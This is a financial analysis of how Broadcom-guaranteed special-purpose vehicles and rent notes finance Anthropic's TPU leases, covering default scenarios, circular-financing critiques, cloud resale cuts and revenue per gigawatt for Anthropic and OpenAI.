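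The reported amounts don't quite match. The three layers total $35.5 billion, slightly more than the $35 billion announced. Augment puts the senior notes at $31 billion, while subtracting the junior debt in the later report from the total gives $30.6 billion. But Broadcom's filing caps its exposure at $29 billion. Either some of the $35 billion is equity that Broadcom doesn't cover, or the cap reflects timing. Broadcom told regulators that its backstop grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as the customer pays rent. If Anthropic starts paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive, the amount at risk never reaches the full senior debt. The $29 billion is the best figure for Broadcom's risk because Broadcom reported it after arranging the deal.

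At those rates, the SPV owes roughly $2.1 billion in interest in a full first year. If the rent repaid all the debt in equal instalments over five years, Anthropic would pay a little over $8 billion a year, or about $42 billion in total. The actual schedule, which would matter a great deal in a default, is not public.

### The $63 billion deal of October

The June deal paid for chips that Anthropic began installing in 2026. Broadcom had to find more financing for the chips due in 2027. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* that Broadcom was talking to Apollo and Blackstone about more than $60 billion of debt for "Anthropic and others". On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion deal for Anthropic alone. The announcement does not name Apollo as a partner. It also does not mention the AI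 XPV Platform, although the structure is the same.

The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt. Blackstone is the only provider of the "committed portion" of the second lien, which implies that the arrangers still had to find lenders for the rest. Broadcom's residual value support equals the amount of the first lien. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*, a Reuters story, cites two people who put the first lien at about $43.5 billion. That leaves about $19.5 billion of the $63 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom.

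Lenders are taking much more of Anthropic's own credit risk than they did in June, when the junior debt was only about $4.4 billion. Broadcom's backstop covered up to 83 percent of the June total and covers 69 percent this time. If lenders thought Anthropic was creditworthy only because of Broadcom's backing, the covered share should have risen.

Still, they were more cautious about the junior debt. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) described a plan for $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. According to a Wallstreetcn headline from 6 October, the banks were starting to sell the senior debt, while the junior debt waited for Anthropic's stock-market listing. That order would make sense if investors readily accepted Broadcom's credit but wanted to see Anthropic's accounts and the money it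 raised in the listing before relying on Anthropic's credit. It doesn't show that any bank refused to take part.

At the June price of up to $35 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion buys at least 1.8 gigawatts. That is about half of the 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's April filing and a little over a third of the 5 gigawatts that Tan expects Anthropic to deploy in 2027. The rest of the 5 gigawatts would cost up to another $112 billion, which would have to come from new deals or from Anthropic's own cash. The full 20 gigawatts that the programme is meant to fund would cost about $700 billion at the June price, or $400 billion at the bottom of Tan's range for Broadcom's products. The June and October deals total $98 billion, so lenders have paid for only a small part of the programme so far. Tan's revenue forecast depends on them continuing to lend on this scale for two more years.

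### What happens if the rent stops

Suppose an SPV buys $10 billion of chips with $7 billion of senior debt, which Broadcom guarantees, and $3 billion of junior debt. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are close to those of the October deal. The SPV repays a fifth of each layer every year for five years. The table shows amounts in billions of dollars and ignores interest, legal costs and Broadcom's other remedies.

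| Rent stops after | Senior debt left | Junior debt left | Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6 | 2.4 | 7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

In the second row, for example, the whole $4 billion from the sale goes to the senior lenders, who are still $1.6 billion short. Broadcom pays them that amount, and the junior lenders get nothing. The senior lenders lose nothing in any row, as long as Broadcom can pay.

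Whether Broadcom and the junior lenders lose money depends on whether the SPV repays its debt faster than the chips lose value. With even repayments, Broadcom has to pay if the chips sell for less than 56 percent of their original price after one year, or less than 28 percent after three years. A slower repayment schedule would remove most of this protection. If the SPV paid only interest for the first three years, it would still owe the full $10 billion, and selling the chips for $4 billion would cost Broadcom $3 billion and the junior lenders another $3 billion. With even repayments, the same sale after three years would cover the remaining debt, so neither would lose money.

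The resale price could easily be low if a lab stops paying, because that is most likely to happen when demand for AI has fallen or when newer chips have made the lab's old ones too expensive to run. A gigawatt of TPUs is also a lot of hardware for Broadcom to sell at once. Google is the obvious buyer because it already runs TPUs and has been short of computing, but with little competition it could offer a low price.

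Instead of selling, Broadcom could take over the lease, which its filing lists as another remedy, then keep the racks running and find a new tenant. That would probably work well if Anthropic had failed for its own reasons and other labs still wanted computing. In a general slump, Broadcom would be paying for chips that nobody needed.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of Broadcom's possible losses on the real deals. If Anthropic stopped paying when both guarantees were at their peak, and all the chips sold for 40 percent of the amount financed, Broadcom would owe about $15 billion on the June deal and $18 billion on the October one, or $33 billion in total. If the chips were worthless, it would owe up to $72.5 billion. Both totals are on the high side, because the June guarantee should be shrinking by the time the October one peaks. Broadcom generated $10.5 billion of cash from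 its operations in the quarter to 3 May. At that rate, it would need a little over nine months of cash flow to cover $33 billion and almost 21 months to cover $72.5 billion.

A default would also damage that cash flow. Anthropic would stop ordering, but Broadcom would still have to meet its unconditional purchase commitments to suppliers, mostly for inventory, of $55.2 billion in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. It could probably sell some of the parts to other customers, but chips designed for one customer are hard to sell to another.

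Broadcom can survive a default on the two deals, but it could not safely keep repeating them. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, according to KSL, but has warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time. If Broadcom guaranteed 69 percent of a $700 billion programme, its guarantees would total more than $480 billion before repayments. It would have to rely on early rent payments to reduce the older guarantees, or persuade lenders to accept smaller ones.

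### Broadcom's loan for the rent

Broadcom's loan of up to $42 billion to Anthropic is separate from the guarantees but supports the same purchases. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, another Reuters story, reports that the loan could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity.

Anthropic never receives cash under the agreement. When rent is due, it can give Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. The interest compounds quarterly. A billion dollars of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Broadcom could also convert notes into Anthropic shares or bring in another company to provide the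 financing.

Anthropic probably regards the notes as a reserve, because selling them to pay rent would be expensive compared with the 5.75 percent that the June deal's senior lenders charge. It told investors that it didn't expect to sell any before its listing. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

The reserve is least dependable in a crisis. Anthropic warned that some defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its ability to use the notes to pay them.

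It is unclear how the notes fit with the October deal. The SPV's lenders need cash, which a note from Anthropic doesn't provide, so if Anthropic paid its rent in notes, Broadcom or its chosen partner would presumably have to pay the SPV. That could prevent the default Broadcom has guaranteed against, but Broadcom would be replacing a guarantee backed by chips with a growing claim on Anthropic itself. Adding the $42 billion to the guarantees would overstate the total risk, since each dollar of rent paid in notes should reduce the debt Broadcom guarantees.

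### OpenAI has no announced deal yet

Both the June and October deals are for Anthropic. Broadcom named OpenAI as a customer when it launched the programme, and the "others" in the August talks may have included OpenAI. But no financing for Jalapeño has become public.

OpenAI will need a large deal if it intends to lease its chips as Anthropic does. At the June price, the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would cost up to $45 billion. If Microsoft buys 40 percent of the chips, as The Decoder reported it was expected to, the remainder would cost about $27 billion. The plan for 2028 is over 5 gigawatts, roughly four times as much as for 2027.

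The delay isn't yet a sign of trouble. The June deal closed just before Anthropic's deployment began, and most of OpenAI's 2027 chips should leave the factory near the end of that year, so OpenAI could wait until the middle of 2027 without causing delays. It may also prefer to wait because lenders will know more about its finances after it has published a prospectus. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares until next year.

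Lenders may also be less willing to accept Jalapeño as security. Google and Anthropic both run TPUs, so a repossessed TPU has at least one other large user. Only OpenAI runs Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues found that the chip isn't specialised for OpenAI's models, but a buyer would still need OpenAI's software, or months of work to replace it. The lenders would probably want Broadcom to guarantee a larger share, or OpenAI to pay more. Microsoft expects to have Jalapeños of its own, so it would be a natural second user. Its promise to take over the chips might be worth nearly as much to lenders as Broadcom's guarantee.

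### Nvidia's alternative

In August, Nvidia announced a financing platform with six firms: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026) reports that the platform aims to bring in more than $500 billion of outside money over the long term. The investors would judge for themselves what AI hardware is worth and lend against that value. By contrast, Broadcom's lenders rely on the chip supplier to absorb much of the risk that the hardware loses its value.

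Nvidia's GPUs are easier to finance because thousands of companies can use them. Cloud providers already rent out older generations, so a lender can estimate what a used GPU might earn. The market for second-hand XPUs barely exists. Designing a chip for one customer makes it cheaper to run but harder to resell, and Broadcom's guarantee partly compensates for the lower resale value. A full comparison of custom chips and GPUs should count the guarantee as a cost, though no one has published a figure for its value. Tan doesn't mention it when he claims that custom chips cost half as much.

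The contrast is less clear in practice, because Nvidia sometimes takes on customers' risks too. According to Hsiao, it was backing OpenAI's lease of the SB Energy campus in June. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was putting a "massive amount of its balance sheet" to work and that Broadcom had to follow. On that view, a supplier of AI chips that refused to offer credit would now lose orders. Apollo and Blackstone have joined both companies' programmes, so they will be able to compare the terms.

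### The charge of circular financing

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier funds the customer that buys its products. The supplier's sales then rise with its own lending and may be a poor measure of what the product is worth to anyone else. Late in a boom, such sales can make demand look stronger than it is. The deal also makes the companies more likely to fail together.

Anthropic has many such ties. Broadcom sells it hardware, guarantees debt for that hardware and offers credit for the rent. Cape Fear Advisors reports that seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares at the public offering price. *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级* (董, 2026) reports that Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, named Anthropic's circular relationships as one factor that will decide its credit rating. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild &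 Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

Tan answers that the demand already exists and the financing only lets the labs meet it. In the October announcement, he said that the need for AI computing was growing "at an extraordinary pace" and that the deal proved capital was available to pay for it. He makes the same argument when he compares the labs to "two geniuses" who need to get to college, but he leaves out that Broadcom is also the seller, like a college that guarantees its own students' loans. Broadcom collects the revenue now and will learn only years later whether the labs can repay what they borrowed.

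The two SPV deals are less circular than they look. Most of the cash comes from banks and investors, who had to be persuaded to provide it, and Broadcom has not guaranteed $19.5 billion of the October money. The rent is meant to come from customers who pay to use Claude. Wallstreetcn puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter, almost 50 percent more than in the second. Lenders who could lose everything would hardly have accepted so large a share of the October deal if Anthropic had no real customers.

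The charge applies more strongly to the $42 billion of notes. If Anthropic uses them, Broadcom will be lending a customer the money to pay for Broadcom's hardware, and its loans could cover up to a third of the rent on the $125.2 billion lease. The suppliers' share purchases raise a similar problem, because part of that money will return to them as payment for chips and cloud services.

Tan's argument also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Strong demand today doesn't show that demand will last the five years Anthropic has to pay rent on each batch of chips. A lender's willingness to fund a project also doesn't prove that the project is sound when the supplier guarantees most of the loan. The October deal shows that capital is available for Anthropic's chips on those terms. The best evidence for Tan would be a large deal in which lenders relied only on the chips and the rent, but Broadcom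 hasn't announced one.

### Does a leased chip count as the lab's own?

A lease gives Anthropic control of the chips but not ownership, so Tan's claim holds for the leased TPUs if first-party compute means control.

A chip's owner also normally gains if it lasts longer than expected and loses if it doesn't, but the lease divides that gain and loss among different parties. If the chips are still useful after Anthropic has paid its last rent, the SPV's owners benefit, unless Anthropic has an option to buy the chips that the public documents don't show. If the chips lose value too quickly and Anthropic defaults, the junior lenders and Broadcom bear the loss. While it keeps paying rent, Anthropic is more like a driver with a long car lease than an owner, which many companies would prefer for equipment that ages as fast as AI chips. Meta and Google normally keep their chips for as long as they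 are worth the electricity, and bear the loss themselves if that is shorter than expected.

Leasing also keeps the SPV's debt off Anthropic's books, which Augment reported was one of the aims. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes onto the lessee's balance sheet when it begins, so a lease for chips that haven't arrived appears only in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic's debt alone therefore leaves out most of what it has promised to pay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) gives the total from the prospectus as $900.9 billion, spread over the years to 2045.

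| Item in Anthropic's filings | Amount |
|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure commitments | $900.9 billion |
| Part of that due in the 12 months after September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Leases signed but not begun at 30 June 2026 | $321.4 billion |
| Five-year lease of TPU capacity | $125.2 billion |
| Convertible notes it could still issue to Amazon, Broadcom and Google | $77 billion |
| Bank credit line | $15 billion |
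| Debt at 30 June 2026, all owed to Amazon | $6.2 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some amounts twice. For example, the TPU lease is probably among the leases that had not begun. But the difference between the first and last rows is very large because other companies are borrowing on Anthropic's behalf.

The established hyperscalers also lease, but they can usually choose whether to lease or buy based on price. In June, Anthropic had less choice because lenders wanted Broadcom to back the debt. Depending on Broadcom for hardware, guarantees and credit makes it harder for Anthropic to bargain with it. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could affect how much computing it gets. In terms of capacity, Anthropic controls the machines but is not yet a hyperscaler "in its own right", because it still needs its chip supplier's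 credit to get most of them.

### Could Anthropic borrow without Broadcom?

Anthropic has had far more money of its own since it listed its shares on 19 November. Ortutay reports that the offering raised $81 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic itself sold almost all the shares, so it received about $79 billion before fees. EconoTimes' *FT* (2026) reports that it already had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. It can easily cover the $70.7 billion due in the next year, even if it has spent some of that cash since June.

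Lenders, however, look at the whole $900.9 billion. Credit-rating agencies grade companies by how likely they are to repay. Grades of BBB- and above are "investment grade", and many insurers and pension funds buy little or no debt rated below that. In June, KBRA, a smaller agency, gave Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. Anthropic provided revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter but no free cash flow, so KBRA's analysts used a risk score in place of a full financial model.

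*OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that both labs' bankers had been pressing for investment-grade ratings. Investors have since become less hopeful. In late October, EconoTimes, citing the Financial Times, reported that Blackstone no longer expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating and had told investors that it could be rated lower. After the listing, Radar Digital found that fund managers expected a BB rating, which is lower than KBRA's. According to 董, none of the three big agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) had rated Anthropic by late October, and its prospectus, unlike SpaceX's, did not clearly promise to seek an investment-grade rating.

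Anthropic owes its existing debt of $6.2 billion to Amazon, as notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors valued those shares at $152.8 billion at the offering price, so Amazon would do much better to take shares than cash, and the debt is not the obstacle to further borrowing. Trzcinka thought the current balance sheet would support an investment-grade rating, but said the rating agencies would also weigh the payments Anthropic has promised and its short history.

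The June deal gives an idea of what Broadcom's guarantee is worth. Junior lenders, who had only Anthropic's credit to rely on, charged 2.75 percentage points more than senior lenders did. On the $43.5 billion of senior debt in October, that difference would cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion a year. The difference is probably too high an estimate for a small loan, because the junior lenders also charged for being second in line, but it may be too low for a very large one, because fewer investors would be allowed to buy the debt. Still, $1.2 billion is less than 2 percent of the payments due in the next year, so Anthropic could afford to do without the guarantee if enough lenders were willing.

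Blackstone and any investors who join it are lending $19.5 billion on Anthropic's credit in the October deal, and banks led by Morgan Stanley have given Anthropic a $15 billion credit line. Anthropic had to provide security for the credit line, but the banks will release that security if two major agencies give Anthropic investment-grade ratings. With such ratings, it could sell ordinary bonds to buy chips, as Meta or Amazon can. Even then, bond sales don't always go smoothly. SpaceX won investment-grade ratings from all three agencies and sold $25 billion of bonds in June, but the bonds then fell in price.

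Anthropic could also spend its new cash on hardware. At the June price, $79 billion would buy at least 2.2 gigawatts, more than the October deal pays for. But Anthropic says it plans to put off large spending on accelerators, and it will want cash for its other commitments, so it will probably keep leasing for now. The terms of its next large chip deal will show most clearly whether it still needs Broadcom's guarantee. If lenders again accept a smaller guarantee, or none, Anthropic will have moved closer to financing itself as the established hyperscalers do.

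## How the labs sell their models and what a gigawatt earns

Tan's last claim is that the labs will sell access to their models directly. Both already do, through their apps and APIs, and they also sell through the big clouds. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, developers can get Claude through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

### Direct sales and the clouds' cut

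In a direct sale, the customer signs up with the lab, which sets the price, sends the bill and keeps the money. In a cloud sale, the customer orders the model through an account it already has with, say, Amazon. Amazon collects the payment, keeps a share and pays the lab the rest. Large companies often prefer this because they have already approved Amazon as a supplier and get a single bill for the model and their other Amazon services.

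There seems to be no public split of either lab's revenue between the two routes. InterCapital ranks the API as Anthropic's largest source of revenue, ahead of direct contracts with companies, but its API figure may include sales through the clouds. The labs' accounts are a better clue. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud such as Amazon's, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud's share as a sales and marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI reports only its own share of certain partner sales as revenue.

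Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that OpenAI's method of counting revenue would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent. That reduction is the clouds' cut, so we can use it to estimate how much Anthropic sells through them. The clouds handle 30 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue if they keep 20 percent of each sale, or 20 to 33 percent if they keep 30 percent. The actual cut isn't public, but direct sales would be at least half of the total if it is 20 percent or more. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the clouds' cut is $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion a quarter.

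OpenAI probably makes even more of its sales directly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a Bloomberg report in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), says OpenAI has over 100 million paying users and gets about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses. Nearly all the consumer half must be direct, since people subscribe to ChatGPT in OpenAI's own app. OpenAI also began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February and said in August that they were bringing in $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of its revenue. (Anthropic has no plan to sell adverts, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).) OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so there is no similar estimate of what Microsoft keeps.

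The accounting difference also bears on Tan's phrase "first party". Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that a company may report the full price if it is the principal in the sale, which depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal even when Amazon sends the bill, so by its own accounting it is already the first party in every sale. But McKenna added that two companies with the same business can reach different conclusions, so Anthropic's accounting is weak evidence of who controls those customer relationships.

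The clouds have some power over Anthropic as sellers of its models. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that when Anthropic's $6.2 billion of notes held by Amazon fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude and also buy it for their own use or products.

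Tan's claim about sales therefore looks mostly true already, but it is little evidence that the labs are becoming hyperscalers, because a lab can sell all its models directly without owning any servers. Claude presumably runs in Amazon's data centres when a customer buys it through Bedrock, and it may well run there when the customer buys from Anthropic, which still rents most of its computing.

### Renting out capacity

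Neither lab appears to rent computing capacity to other companies, which is the main business of Amazon Web Services. InterCapital describes what Anthropic sells as "access to Claude", and the reports of OpenAI's revenue mention subscriptions, business products, its API and adverts. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in November 2025 that the company was looking at ways to sell computing capacity more directly to other companies and to individuals.

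It would be odd for either lab to start now, because both are short of capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead, according to its amended prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic would have little reason to pay extra for computing at short notice if it had capacity to spare.

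The ability to rent out capacity would matter more in a slump. If demand for Google's own services falls, Google can offer the idle machines to its cloud customers. An AI developer doesn't need a general cloud business to do this, since SpaceXAI has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Anthropic would need its providers' permission to sublet most of its capacity, and it is unclear whether its contracts allow this. A lab that can't rent out capacity has to use all of it for its own models or pay for idle machines.

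### What Tan counts in a gigawatt

Tan says that a strong lab could earn $30 billion of annual recurring revenue (ARR) from each gigawatt, against about $10 billion a year in operating costs. ARR is current income from subscriptions and usage expressed as a yearly rate, which differs greatly from a year's actual sales for companies growing as fast as these two. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10.0 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, but 凤凰网 puts its yearly rate at the end of September at about $50 billion. Revenue from API customers is also less certain to recur than the term suggests, because they pay for what they use and can stop at any time.

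ARR figures can also be unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says the $50 billion OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

The $10 billion of costs is about right if it includes the chips. Spreading the debt from Anthropic's June deal evenly over five years gives a rent of a little over $8 billion a year for one gigawatt. OpenAI has budgeted $9 billion per gigawatt for a site in Georgia, and a site at that price would add a little under $1 billion a year over 20 years, with interest. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost roughly $0.5 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. The total is just under $10 billion. Tan's figure would be several times too high if it excluded the chips.

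His figure therefore covers the cost of having and running a gigawatt. It leaves out the lab's salaries, marketing and research, and the cloud providers' share of sales. A lab that uses half of a gigawatt to train its next model still pays the full $10 billion but has only half the machines to earn money with. Tan's $20 billion margin has to cover all of this before the lab makes a profit.

### What the labs earn now

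Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16,956 million, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate. The capacity that produced it is less certain. Published estimates of Anthropic's capacity are 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and 5 gigawatts for 2026, so if it added capacity steadily through 2026, it had about 3.7 gigawatts in the middle of the quarter. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and the buildings that opened at Abilene during 2026 would bring it to about 2.5 gigawatts, not counting anything it added elsewhere.

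| Lab | Third-quarter revenue, yearly rate | Capacity assumed | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion | 2.5 GW | $27 billion |
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion | 3.7 GW | $18 billion |
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion | 5 GW | $14 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 1.9 GW | $21 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 2.5 GW | $16 billion |

No row reaches $30 billion. Using OpenAI's rate at the end of September would raise its figures to $26 billion and $20 billion, and counting its partner sales in full would raise them a little more. But these estimates depend heavily on capacity figures that neither lab has confirmed for 2026.

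Revenue per gigawatt can also be estimated from Anthropic's accounts, without knowing how many gigawatts it uses. The company reports its "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts this ratio below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 and at 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Tan's figures imply a ratio of 3. At his cost of $10 billion per gigawatt, a ratio of 2.08 means revenue of about $21 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the middle row for Anthropic in the table, which is some evidence that both estimates are roughly right.

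In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later, it spent 55 percent of its revenue on them. Zinner reports that the prospectus attributes the lower share to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already committed to.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing probably fell in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing alone, nearly as much as it had spent on all computing in the second quarter. If the rest of its capacity cost as much as the second-quarter total, it earned about $1.60 for each dollar it spent on computing. Anthropic was paying a premium to get capacity quickly, so the ratio could recover as cheaper long-term capacity opens. But the premium also shows that Tan's $10 billion figure depends on a lab being able to wait for that capacity.

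Serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and research and training took the rest. Revenue for the six months was $16.3 billion, so each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $5.50 or more. (The true figure could be lower. If part of the clouds' cut pays for the machines that run Claude on their platforms, some of the cost of serving customers is recorded under marketing.)

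Tan's three-to-one ratio is too high for all of a lab's computing and too low for the part that earns money. Going by Anthropic's first-half results, a lab would earn $30 billion from a gigawatt if it used a little over half the gigawatt to serve customers. Anthropic could reach $30 billion by shifting machines from research, if enough people wanted to buy the extra output. But it would risk falling behind on the next model, and customers pay high prices only for models among the best.

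The same gigawatt can earn much more or much less depending on what a rival released that month. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent, after more than doubling in the quarter before, while OpenAI grew by almost 50 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slowdown on a period of weaker relative model quality and on concerns about how long it keeps customers' data for one of its models, and calls OpenAI's competing Astra impressive.

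### Tan's figures for the whole industry

In September, Tan also estimated that, across the industry, companies spend about $200 billion a year generating tokens and AI models bring in about $150 billion. By his estimate, closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, account for at least 75 percent of the revenue but only about half of the tokens. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generate the other half.

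Overall, the industry earns 75 cents for each dollar it spends. If costs are proportional to tokens, closed models account for $100 billion of the spending and earn $112.5 billion. That is about $1.13 per dollar, compared with the $3 Tan expects a strong lab to earn. On the same assumption, open models earn just under 40 cents per dollar.

Tan said "at least 75 percent", so the closed models' share could be higher. The table shows how much a higher share, among other changes, would change the result.

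| Assumption | Closed models' revenue | Closed models' cost | Revenue per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's figures, cost follows tokens | $112.5 billion | $100 billion | $1.13 |
| Closed models get 90% of revenue | $135 billion | $100 billion | $1.35 |
| Closed models get all the revenue | $150 billion | $100 billion | $1.50 |
| A closed token costs 50% more than an open one | $112.5 billion | $120 billion | $0.94 |
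| Closed models run at half the cost | $112.5 billion | $50 billion | $2.25 |
| 90% of revenue at half the cost | $135 billion | $50 billion | $2.70 |

A larger share of revenue can't close the gap by itself, because even 100% of revenue would come to only $1.50. The best closed models are probably larger than most open ones and cost more to run per token, so the fourth row may be more accurate than the first, which would make the gap wider.

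Cheaper computing helps much more. If custom chips halve the cost, as Tan claims, closed models would earn $2.25 per dollar. Tan would presumably make this argument, but the figure, from the fifth row, assumes that all costs halve, including electricity and buildings, while his claim is about chips. The labs would also have to keep the saving. OpenAI's recent growth came partly from price changes, according to 凤凰网. If rivals all get cheaper chips, competition will probably pass much of the benefit on to customers, and a gigawatt would then produce many more tokens without earning much more money.

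The rest of the gap may arise because Tan's average includes the many tokens that earn nothing directly. Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it, and Google uses its models in its search engine without charging for them. Researchers also generate huge numbers of tokens in reinforcement learning. If the $200 billion includes these tokens, it is a poor measure of what it costs to serve a paying customer.

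Anthropic's accounts suggest that this matters a lot. In September, the company was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, which would be well over half of the $112.5 billion for all closed models. At its first-half ratio, serving those customers would cost less than $12 billion a year. The other closed models would then earn around $47 billion on $88 billion of costs, or a little over 50 cents per dollar of cost. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from different sources and periods, but it makes Tan's two sets of numbers easier to reconcile. A strong lab with mostly paying customers can do far better than the average, which is low because so much of the industry gives its tokens away.

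The industry total may be too low. OpenAI's annualized revenue in early September was over $40 billion, according to Axios, so the two labs together were earning about $105 billion a year. If closed models earn 75 percent of $150 billion, that leaves less than $8 billion for all other closed models combined. Either closed models' share is well above 75 percent or the total was already out of date when Tan gave it.

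### Whether the income could carry the spending

The two labs are in very different financial positions. The table shows each company's operating result by its own measure. OpenAI adjusts its figure to leave out some costs, while Anthropic does not.

| Lab and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
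| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss |
| OpenAI, third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion despite the expensive short-term computing. The cloud providers' cut was also larger than the loss, so Anthropic would have made a profit if it had sold everything directly, although it would probably have lost some customers.

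OpenAI's loss would be larger if it were calculated the way Anthropic's is. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Pay in shares doesn't use cash, and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, so OpenAI's cash needs could be higher or lower than $10.9 billion a quarter. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, but to break even it would still have to more than double its revenue without spending any more.

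Thuener, Broadcom's finance chief, told analysts that the guarantees on the labs' chips were low risk, in part because of "the strong profitability trajectory of these labs". That fits Anthropic's first half, but at OpenAI only the margin is improving, while the loss is still growing.

A hyperscaler that buys everything outright would pay roughly $44 billion per gigawatt, based on the June price for hardware and the Georgia budget for the site. Five gigawatts in a year would cost about $220 billion, the same as Amazon's guidance for its total capital spending in 2026. Anthropic can't pay for that from its income. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, which would buy less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

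Leasing is easier to afford, since five gigawatts would cost $50 billion a year at Tan's figure. But Anthropic has already committed to pay $70.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. From December, the SpaceX contracts alone should cost about $3.1 billion a month, although Anthropic can end them in 2027 with notice.

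To keep revenue at 2.08 times the cost of computing, as in the second quarter, Anthropic would need about $147 billion in revenue over those 12 months, against $70.7 billion in computing costs. It would reach that by growing about a third every quarter, which is slower than its growth in the third quarter but very fast for a company this size. If it grew by 15 percent a quarter instead, revenue would be about $97 billion. That would cover the computing and leave about $27 billion for salaries, the cloud providers' share of sales and everything else. If revenue stopped growing, the computing would cost more than Anthropic earned, and it would have to cover the shortfall with money it has raised.

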